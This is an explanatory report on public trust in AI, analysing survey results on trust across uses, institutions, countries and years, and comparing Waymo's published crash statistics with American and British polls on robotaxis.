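Survey respondents may picture different things when they read "AI", such as a chatbot or a killer robot. Gillespie and colleagues reduced this problem by randomly assigning each person to one of four versions of the questions. Three versions each described a particular use of AI, and the fourth asked about AI systems in general.

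| Version | Willing to trust | Neither | Unwilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in health care | 52% | 18% | 30% |
| AI systems in general | 45% | 19% | 36% |
| Generative AI | 44% | 19% | 37% |
| AI in human resources | 42% | 19% | 39% |

Health care's ten-point lead over human resources is very unlikely to be due to chance, because roughly 12,000 people answered each version. The lead also can't come from different kinds of people answering different questions, because the versions were assigned at random. Health care was also the most trusted use in 42 of the 47 countries. Comparisons within one country are much less certain, since only about 250 people per country answered each version. Even with a perfectly random sample, a result of 50% from 250 people has a margin of error of about six points.

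The wording may have raised trust in the use of AI in health care. The health care description said the system was "used to improve the diagnosis of disease", which assumes that it works, and added that doctors use it to inform their decisions. The human resources description mentioned predicting which employees are likely to quit, something few employees would want their manager to know. A fairer comparison would describe both systems as equally accurate and well supervised.

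Gillespie and colleagues suggest that people see a direct benefit in better diagnosis and already trust doctors. If they are right about doctors, part of the 52% is trust in the medical profession. The figure also combines answers to two questions. More people were willing to share information with a health care AI system (57%), as patients routinely do with doctors, than to rely on its output (48%).

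### The tool, its maker and its regulator

A person can trust a chatbot, distrust the company that made it, and doubt that the government can control either. Several surveys ask about one or more of these. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* covers Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Ipsos' *The British reserve* compares Britain with the 32-country average in the polling company's 2026 survey. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual collection of data about AI, includes results from the 2025 edition of the Ipsos survey, which covered 23,216 adults in 30 countries.

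| Who or what people judge | What the question was about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A type of tool | Willingness to trust generative AI (Gillespie and colleagues, 2024–25) | 44% |
| A particular tool | Trust in ChatGPT (Reuters Institute, 2025) | 29% |
| Large technology companies | At least moderate confidence that they develop and use AI in the public's interest (Gillespie and colleagues, 2024–25) | 64% in advanced economies, 84% in emerging ones |
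| Companies that use AI | Trust that they will protect personal data (Ipsos, 2026) | 47% |
| The respondent's own government | Trust that it will regulate AI responsibly (Stanford HAI, 2025) | 54% |

These figures can't be ranked against each other because the questions, countries and dates differ. The 29% for ChatGPT, for example, is a share of all respondents, including those who had never heard of it. Most of the less famous chatbots were trusted by fewer than 10% of people, largely because few people had heard of them. In each of the six countries except the United Kingdom, more people trusted ChatGPT than distrusted it.

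The figure for large technology companies also depends on whether moderate confidence counts as trust. In advanced economies, 30% of respondents had high confidence in these companies, 34% moderate and 36% low, so someone could quote either 30% or 64% as the share who trust them, depending on what they wanted to show.

News reports from later in 2026 suggest that people in some countries think worse of AI companies than of the technology. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026), published in August, describes surveys in Europe and America in which distrust extended to the executives who promote AI. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026), published in October, reports that three in five Britons said they weren't fans of the AI giants. But disliking a company is different from distrusting it, just as a customer can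 dislike an airline and still trust it to land the plane.

Questions about leaders are even harder to interpret. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), a poll question from 13 November, asked about "the leaders of major AI companies" as a group. People who trust one chief executive and distrust another have to average their opinions of the two, and people who can't name any will probably answer from their general opinion of rich businesspeople. The phrase "in general" also leaves unspecified what the leaders are trusted to do.

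Polls about AI brands mix trust in a tool with trust in its maker. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found that seven of the ten leading AI brands had lost net trust in the United States over the previous year. Net trust is normally the share of people who trust a brand minus the share who distrust it. The company xAI fell furthest, by 5.5 points, while Google's chatbot Gemini gained six. A person's answer about xAI may reflect their opinion of its chatbot, its owner or both. Net figures also don't show how many people have an opinion, since a brand that 30% trust and 20% distrust has the same score as one that 55% trust and 45% distrust.

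Small differences in wording may greatly affect how much trust people say they have in regulators. In the Ipsos survey of spring 2025, 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any of the 30 countries. In a Pew survey the same spring, 44% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI effectively. Some people may think the government can control AI companies but doubt its motives. The two organisations also recruit people differently, which could explain part of the gap.

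People who distrust the regulator may still want more regulation. In a separate 2025 survey across the American states, which Stanford HAI also includes, 41% expected federal regulation of AI not to go far enough and 27% expected it to go too far. Pew also surveyed people in 25 countries, where the median share who trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively was 53%, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China.

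People who trust institutions more tend to trust AI more. In Gillespie and colleagues' model, the strongest predictor of trust in AI was a combination of confidence in the organisations that develop and use it and a belief that current laws make it safe (0.62). Knowles and Richards's theory of public trust would predict this. However, each person answered all the questions in one sitting, so someone with a generally favourable view of AI may have given favourable answers throughout. Gillespie and colleagues call these predictors "drivers" of trust, but warn that the survey can't establish causes.

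### Why people use AI that they say they don't trust

OpenAI had 100 million users two months after it released ChatGPT in late 2022, and 1.2 billion weekly users by September 2026, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. Surveys also show rapid growth. Weekly use of generative AI rose from 18% to 34% between 2024 and 2025 in the six countries that the Reuters Institute studied. Ipsos' August 2026 summary, *Artificial Intelligence*, reports that 24% of Americans use AI tools "often", up from 17% the previous autumn. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reports that half of Britons use AI every week despite concerns about privacy and trust.

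Part of the contrast between these numbers and the polls on trust comes from comparing different things. In the Melbourne survey, 66% of people used AI at least every few months and 46% were willing to trust it, so at least 20% used it without being willing to trust it. But most of them used chatbots, while the trust question might have been about hiring software. Someone can, without contradiction, use ChatGPT for recipes and not trust a program to choose between job applicants. When the Reuters Institute asked about ChatGPT itself, more people trusted it (29%) than used it every week (22%).

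Trust and use also had a correlation of 0.48 in the Melbourne survey, so trust accounts for about 23% of the variation in use, and other factors could explain the rest.

One explanation for why people use AI they don't fully trust is that they mostly use it when little depends on the answer. About half of those who see AI-generated answers in search results trust them, but the Reuters Institute found that this trust is conditional for subjects such as health and politics, where many people check other sources. A wrong answer about the capital of Australia does little harm, so a person can accept what the AI says without trusting it much.

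Convenience is another explanation for why people use AI they don't fully trust. In the Melbourne survey, most people with experience of AI said it had saved time or made work more efficient. A tool that is right most of the time can be worth using for a first draft, even if the user would never send that draft unread.

Checking AI output also lets people use AI without trusting it much, but checking seems too rare to explain most of the use. Only a third of people who see AI-generated search answers say they consistently click through to the sources, and 28% say they rarely or never do. In the Melbourne survey, two thirds of employees said they had relied on AI output without evaluating it, and more than half said they had made mistakes at work because of AI. The true figures may be higher, because few employees would exaggerate their own carelessness.

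Some people have little choice about encountering or using AI. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 54% had seen an AI-generated search answer in the previous week, whether or not they wanted one. Half of the employees in the Melbourne survey felt they would be left behind if they didn't use AI. But about 70% of employees who used AI at work chose free public tools, while about 42% used tools their employer provided, which suggests that much AI use at work is voluntary.

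Low stakes and convenience are therefore the best-supported reasons, though none of these surveys asked the same people to weigh all four. Lack of choice probably matters more for people about whom decisions are made, such as job applicants, whom usage figures leave out. As in the laboratory experiments on moral advice, people's behavior is a poor guide to how much they trust AI.

### Differences between countries

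In the Melbourne survey, 57% of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced ones. The gaps between individual countries were much larger.

| Country | Willing to trust AI | Use AI at least every few months | Share of the sample with a degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 79% | 92% | 78% |
| India | 76% | 92% | 87% |
| Norway | 54% | 71% | 61% |
| Hungary | 54% | 50% | 31% |
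| United States | 41% | 53% | 56% |
| Japan | 28% | 50% | 57% |
| Finland | 25% | 55% | 35% |

The last column is a reason for caution, because nearly nine in ten of the Indians surveyed had a degree, a far higher share than in India as a whole. Gillespie and colleagues found that differences in age and education did not explain the differences between countries. Their analysis is useful, but it can only compare people who took part, so it can't show what people without internet access think of AI.

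People in different countries may also use the same scale differently. People in some cultures favour strong answers and those in others favour moderate ones, and "somewhat willing to trust" may sound more positive in one language than in another. The researchers had each questionnaire translated and then had someone else translate it back into English, which catches mistakes in meaning but not differences in how readily people agree with survey questions.

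A general habit of agreeing can't fully explain why people in emerging economies report more trust. Such a habit would also make them report more worry, but 56% of them were worried, compared with 64% in advanced economies. A habit of giving positive answers would still fit the data. Researchers could test for this by having people in every country rate the same fictional system, described in enough detail that they should agree about it. If Nigerians rated even a plainly bad system higher than Finns did, some of the gap in trust would come from how people use the scale.

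Other surveys find a broadly similar pattern, which makes it less likely to be an accident of one questionnaire. In the 2025 Ipsos survey, people in Southeast Asia were among the most optimistic about AI, and people in Europe and North America were generally less excited and more nervous. Trust in governments also varied widely, from 31% in the United States to 81% in Singapore. However, people in some countries may hesitate to criticise their government in a survey. In the Melbourne survey, confidence in the government's use of AI was highest in China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, India, Singapore and Norway. The risks of criticising the government are very different across these countries.

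Even a real difference in trust between two countries doesn't show that either trusts AI too much or too little. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that AI may offer more in places where doctors and other professionals are scarce. A diagnostic program that is right 80% of the time could greatly help a patient who would otherwise see nobody, but it could be worse than a specialist for a patient who has one nearby.

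Trust in AI does not simply follow trust in the state either. Hungarians were among the more trusting Europeans in the Melbourne survey, but only 33% of Hungarians in the Ipsos survey trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. In Japan, trust was low on both measures.

### Whether trust rose as AI improved

Polls show no general rise in public trust in AI between 2023 and 2026, even though AI systems became much more capable in that period. This suggests that public trust does not follow technical quality.

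Gillespie and colleagues compared survey results from 17 countries in late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, with results from two years later. The share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43%, and the share who thought it trustworthy fell from 63% to 56%. The share who were worried about it rose from 49% to 62%, and the share of employees who used it at work rose from 54% to 67%. Average willingness to rely on AI fell from 4.3 to 4.0 on the seven-point scale, a larger drop than if the only change had been people just above the cut-off for "willing" moving one step down.

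Responses to Pew's surveys also became more negative. In 2021, Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI outnumbered those who were more excited than concerned by about two to one, and by 2026 the ratio was more than five to one. However, in 2021 Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave recognising speech and pictures as examples, which may have sounded more harmless than "AI" does now.

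The Ipsos surveys found more positive attitudes toward AI. The table shows the average share of people who agreed with two statements about products and services that use AI.

| Statement | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They have more benefits than drawbacks | 52% | 54% | 55% | 59% |
| They make me nervous | 39% | 52% | 50% | 52% |

Opinion of AI's benefits improved slowly, while nervousness about AI rose sharply in the year after ChatGPT appeared and then stayed about the same. Some of these shifts may be due to changes in which countries took part. Neither statement is about trust. Agreement with the statement about trusting companies to protect personal data hardly changed, from 50% in 2023 to 47% in 2026.

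Whether opinion appears to be rising or falling can depend on which years are compared. In Britain, the share of people who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI rose by five points between 2022 and 2025, according to Stanford HAI. But Ipsos reports that it fell from 46% in 2023 to 38% in 2026. Both can be true because they cover different periods, and a newspaper could cite either one as the trend in British opinion.

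Morning Consult found that trust in ChatGPT and Gemini had risen over the previous year in nearly every market it tracked, and that distrust was concentrated in rich English-speaking countries. People in London and São Paulo can use much the same chatbots, so improvements in the chatbots can't by themselves explain why trust is so much lower in London. Local news, politics and worries about jobs are more likely reasons.

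Gillespie and colleagues suggest that trust fell because people used AI more and saw its mistakes. This is plausible, even though the people in their survey who used AI more also trusted it more. People who already trusted AI may have been more willing to try it, and they could have lost some of that trust while still trusting it more than others did. The two surveys sampled different people, so they can't show whether any individual's trust fell after they started using AI.

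The share of AI users who trust it can fall without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 18 of every 100 people use AI, and 80% of them trust it. Another 16 then start using it because their colleagues do, and only 40% of these new users trust it. The share of all users who trust it falls to 61%.

AI experts are more optimistic than the public about AI's effects in some areas. In Pew surveys from 2024, which Stanford HAI summarises, 84% of American AI experts and 44% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on medical care over the next 20 years. For elections, the figures were 11% and 9%. Perhaps experts' knowledge of what AI can do makes them more hopeful where the main question is whether it works, and has little effect where the question is how other people will use it. But people who expect good things from AI are also more likely to work in the field, so the experts may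 have been optimistic before they became experts.

Even if trust had risen, a correlation over time could not show why. With only two surveys, anything else that rose between them, such as benchmark scores or the number of users, would correlate perfectly with trust, whether or not it affected trust. More surveys would help only a little, because AI's abilities, its publicity and its effects on work have all grown together. Researchers would learn more by following people from before they first use a system, recording the errors those people notice, and comparing them with similar people who start later.

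## Driverless taxis: comparing a safety record with public trust

Robotaxis, or driverless taxis, allow a more direct comparison between polls and a technical metric than AI in general does. Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, publishes how far its cars have driven and how often they have crashed, and pollsters have asked Americans about self-driving cars for years. Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers do, yet most American drivers say they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car.

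### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company estimates how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. It released these results in September 2026:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
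|---|---|---|---|
| Someone was seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Anyone was injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

The crash data come from reports that robotaxi companies must send to the federal road safety agency. Waymo counts a crash whoever caused it, and classifies it by the worst injury to anyone involved, including pedestrians and people in other cars. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car or its car was legally parked, because police records of human crashes don't count such vehicles either. A crash counts as serious only if a police report records a death or an incapacitating injury.

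The human figures come from state police records and estimates of how far people drive in the same counties. Waymo includes only passenger vehicles in these figures and leaves out freeways. It then adjusts for where in each county its own cars drive. Suppose human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 1 in the suburbs, and drive equally far in both. Their average is 2.5. If robotaxis do 80% of their driving downtown, the fair benchmark is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.4.

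For injury crashes, Waymo also raises the human crash rate to allow for the estimated 32% that nobody reports to the police. Without this correction, the 82% reduction would be about 74%. Waymo doesn't correct the figures for serious crashes and airbag deployments in this way, which probably makes human drivers look somewhat safer than they are.

Waymo counts the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. Comparing a robotaxi's record with the number of human crashes per mile would therefore make the robotaxi look about twice as dangerous as an equally good human driver.

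The 95% figure depends on very few events. Waymo says its cars had 55 fewer serious crashes than the benchmark predicts, which means they had about 3 where human drivers would have had about 58. Rare events such as crashes roughly follow a Poisson distribution, and a count of 3 is compatible with a long-run average from 0.6 to 8.8. The true reduction could therefore be from about 85% to 99%.

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because its cars haven't driven far enough. An independent study of the same cities, described below, found that human drivers were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes over the distance Waymo has covered, so one crash more or less would change the comparison considerably.

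### Criticisms of the comparison

An obvious objection is that Waymo is assessing its own safety. The method has been peer reviewed, but Waymo researchers helped write *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), which applied it to the first 56.7 million miles. Anyone can download the crash data and repeat the calculation, but a better reply is that other researchers used a different method and reached a similar conclusion.

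For *Rise of the machines*, a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read companies' descriptions of 736 crashes from July 2021 to December 2024. They judged that only 22% were serious enough that a reasonable person might have reported them to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. That rate is 68% lower, with a confidence interval of 60% to 75%. The cars also had 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

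Even this study had to take the mileage from Waymo, because no federal rule requires companies to report it. If Waymo had overstated its mileage by 10%, the reduction would fall from 68% to 65%, so a modest error would not change the conclusion. Waymo's competitors don't publish enough mileage data for the same comparison, and Waymo's results are weak evidence of how safe its competitors' cars are.

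The results for individual cities vary much more. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo had 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix and 71% fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco and 3% more in Austin. The Austin figure is nearly meaningless because Waymo had only 2 crashes there, compared with the 1.9 predicted from the human rate. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the smaller reduction in San Francisco, but the choice of area probably matters too.

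Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the benchmark in the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues is 1.27. Correcting for unreported crashes would raise the lower figure only to about 1.9. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from geography, because the IIHS study uses drivers across a region that includes Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo adjusts for the streets its cars use. Waymo's approach seems fairer, but its result depends heavily on a statistical adjustment that few people could check. Against the lower benchmark, Waymo still had about 76% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, although that figure is based on only five crashes.

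Critics also say that the average human driver is a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, texting or driving aggressively. Waymo replies that these people are on the road, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive drivers cover. If careful drivers crashed half as often as average ones, Waymo would still have about 90% fewer serious crashes and about 64% fewer injury crashes than those careful drivers. Waymo also cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

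Another objection is that an empty robotaxi has nobody inside to injure. This does bias the injury figures. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars involved in crashes were empty, and 81% of the empty cars' crashes caused only property damage, compared with 55% when the car had passengers. But Waymo replies convincingly that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes with airbag deployments fell by as much as crashes with injuries.

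The emphasis on severe crashes is more debatable. Waymo (2025) says in its release notes that it refocused its safety website on the most severe outcomes that June. It also does best on these outcomes, and someone who read only the headline would not learn that the reduction is smaller for ordinary collisions. Severe crashes matter most, though, and police records of them are more complete. Waymo's replies don't resolve the problem of missing police reports. If Waymo can't get a report in time, it marks the crash as "unknown" rather than serious. Three more serious crashes would lower the 95% reduction to about 90%.

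None of these criticisms comes close to reversing the result for the roads Waymo's cars have used. Those roads don't include freeways or snowy areas, and Waymo has already mapped them, as Quartz (2026) notes. The figures also combine software versions from several years, so they can't show whether the latest version is better or worse than the one before.

### What the polls ask

AAA, the American motoring association, surveys drivers every year about self-driving vehicles. In 2025, 13% said they would trust riding in one, 61% were afraid to and 26% were unsure, according to InsideEVs' *American Still Afraid of Robotaxis*. Kelley Blue Book's *Survey* reports that 53% would choose not to ride in a robotaxi, and that AAA questioned 888 people, with a margin of error of 4.4 points.

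AAA asks about self-driving vehicles in general, and people may not be thinking of Waymo when they answer. Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars* reports that in 2023, 22% of Americans expected driver-assistance systems with names like Autopilot to drive a car without supervision. Someone who has read about crashes involving those systems might reasonably be afraid, but Waymo's record wouldn't be relevant to that fear.

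The University of Southern California asked about robotaxis more directly in a survey of 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County, where Waymo's cars are a common sight, between February and May 2026. MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that 5% had used a driverless ride service in the previous year, compared with 28% who had used a service with drivers, such as Uber. Only 9% considered driverless vehicles safe from crashes, the lowest figure for any form of transport in the survey.

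This is the clearest mismatch between the safety record and the survey. By the end of June, Waymo's cars had driven 67 million miles in Los Angeles without a serious-injury crash, while about ten would be expected at the human benchmark rate. But the survey doesn't show what people doubted. Its report acknowledges that they may have distrusted the technology or worried about how other drivers would react to it.

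People in Britain have had less chance to form an opinion from experience. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, published in November 2026, found that Britons were the most wary of the eight nationalities, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?*, from the same month, found that most Londoners felt uncomfortable but tended to believe that these cars would one day be as safe as human-driven ones.

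### Whether trust has followed the safety record

The table compares Waymo's safety record with AAA's polls and, for 2026, YouGov's tracking of the Waymo brand. The mileage is cumulative. The reductions for 2023 and 2024 come from Teoh and colleagues' crash rates for those years, while later reductions cover all of Waymo's driverless miles up to the time of the analysis. The 85% figure comes from *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* (Harvey, 2025), and AAA's 2022 to 2024 results on fear come from Teslarati (2024).

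| Year | Waymo's driverless miles and safety record | American opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Under 1 million miles, too few to judge | 55% afraid; 15% would trust |
| 2023 | 10 million; 57% fewer police-reportable crashes | 68% afraid |
| 2024 | 50 million; 71% fewer police-reportable crashes | 66% afraid; 9% would trust |
| 2025 | 127 million by September; 85% fewer serious crashes over the first 57 million | 61% afraid; 13% would trust |
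| 2026 | 271 million by June; 95% fewer serious crashes | Impression of Waymo falling; consideration rising |

The two series don't move together consistently. Fear rose by 13 points between 2022 and 2023, when Waymo had driven too little to justify a change in either direction. It then fell by seven points over two years as the evidence of safety grew. That fits the idea that trust slowly follows performance, but the last part of the fall, from 66% to 61%, is small enough to be due to chance, and trust in 2025 was still no higher than in 2022.

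Other surveys don't show much improvement either. AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026), based on a separate yearly survey, found that comfort with fully automated robotaxis declined over that period. Tarantas News' *Self-driving cars are clearer than ever, but Americans still won't get in* reports that trust in self-driving stood at 39 out of 100 in 2026 on an index from the research firm J.D. Power and an MIT consortium. The score was the same two years earlier, even though the share of people who could correctly define full automation had risen from 43% to 58%.

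YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (October 2026) found that Americans' general impression of Waymo had declined during the year, while the share who would consider using it had grown faster. Waymo had begun its first national advertising campaign in June, according to MediaPost's *Ride Share Companies Waymo, Lyft Lean Into Safety, Cost Savings* (2026), and was expanding to new cities. Either the campaign or the expansion could make more people consider a ride without changing their view of Waymo's safety.

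Public trust would not necessarily rise every year even if everyone knew the safety record. Waymo's cars had 79% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over their first 56.7 million miles and 82% fewer over 271 million, so the estimate changed little but became more certain. A well-informed person could have become confident in 2025 and had little reason to change their mind since.

### Riders and non-riders

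Few Americans can judge driverless cars from experience. In Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026), more than nine in ten adults surveyed that February said they never had. A spokesman quoted in AAA's *For Many Americans, Concept of Self-Driving Is Cause for Concern* expects some of the fear to subside as people try the technology. But with so few riders, even a large effect would barely change the results of a national poll. If a first ride raised the share who trust self-driving cars from 13% to 80% among that 5%, the national figure would rise by only about three points.

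Comparing riders with everyone else also wouldn't reliably measure how riding affects trust, because riders choose to ride. Suppose 13 people in every 100 trust self-driving cars, and 5 of those 13 take a ride. All of the riders then trust the cars, compared with 8% of the non-riders, although riding hasn't changed anyone's mind. The groups differ in other ways too. In the Los Angeles survey, younger people and people with degrees were more likely to have used a driverless service. The 5% who had used one were only about 64 people, so a percentage based on their answers has a margin of error of about 12 points.

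A fairer test would give free rides to people chosen by lottery and compare their trust with that of people who entered and lost. Even if the winners came to trust the cars more, they could not have learned the crash rate from their own rides. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have an injury crash about once every 265,000 miles, a distance that would take someone about 1,000 years to cover with one five-mile taxi ride a week. A rider learns whether the car brakes smoothly and arrives at the right place, which may or may not be a good guide to how rarely it hurts people.

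### Why the gap persists

Limited exposure to robotaxis helps explain why people remain unsure about them, but not why comfort with them declined as more appeared on the roads. News of crashes might explain that decline. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Insurance Journal's *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (2018) reported in May that the share of American drivers afraid of driverless vehicles had risen from 63% to 73%. In October 2023 a car operated by Waymo's rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Teoh and colleagues think these two crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down both companies' programmes.

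The timing supports this better for Uber than for Cruise. AAA's figure had already jumped to 68% in early 2023, months before the Cruise crash, and was slightly lower the following year. Still, people hear about robotaxi crashes far more often than you would expect from how few there are. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* points out that Americans report more than 15,000 ordinary crashes to the police every day, and few of those make the news.

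People may also hold machines to a higher standard. The head of the Governors Highway Safety Association complains in the association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that the public expects driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. In a YouGov survey (2026), 75% of Americans called driving a car very or somewhat safe, so "safer than a human driver" may not sound like much of an improvement to them. A stricter standard isn't necessarily irrational, since a flaw in Waymo's software could affect every car that runs it.

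Loss of control alone is a less convincing explanation. Passengers don't control an ordinary taxi or a train either, and the AAA Foundation found that comfort with fully automated trains and subways rose while comfort with robotaxis fell. Perhaps people mind the lack of a driver more on a crowded street, where they expect that someone will need to improvise. Malfunction was the most common concern in the foundation's survey at every level of automation.

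Some people may know Waymo's figures and not believe them. A Texas poll described by Ardary (2026), in *Poll*, found support for the idea of self-driving vehicles and demands for stronger safety standards and more accountability from companies. That suggests people want someone other than the company to vouch for the cars. The IIHS study does this to some extent, but the researchers had to remove hundreds of duplicate records and read the crash descriptions themselves. They warn that nobody can keep doing this as the number of robotaxis grows, and want the government to collect mileage and crash data in a form researchers can use immediately.

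Other worries would remain even if everyone accepted the crash rates. *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (Turnbull, 2026) mentions reports of Waymo cars driving past stopped school buses, into an active crime scene and into floodwater, where passengers were stranded. A car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting a child adds nothing to the crash rate, but a parent has good reason to trust it less. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* describes protests after Waymo cars killed animals, which don't count as injured people in the company's comparison.

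Factors that crash rates don't measure can also increase trust in robotaxis. In the Los Angeles survey, 21% of women considered driverless services safe from harassment or crime, compared with 13% for services with a driver. A woman travelling alone at night may trust the car mainly because it has no driver.
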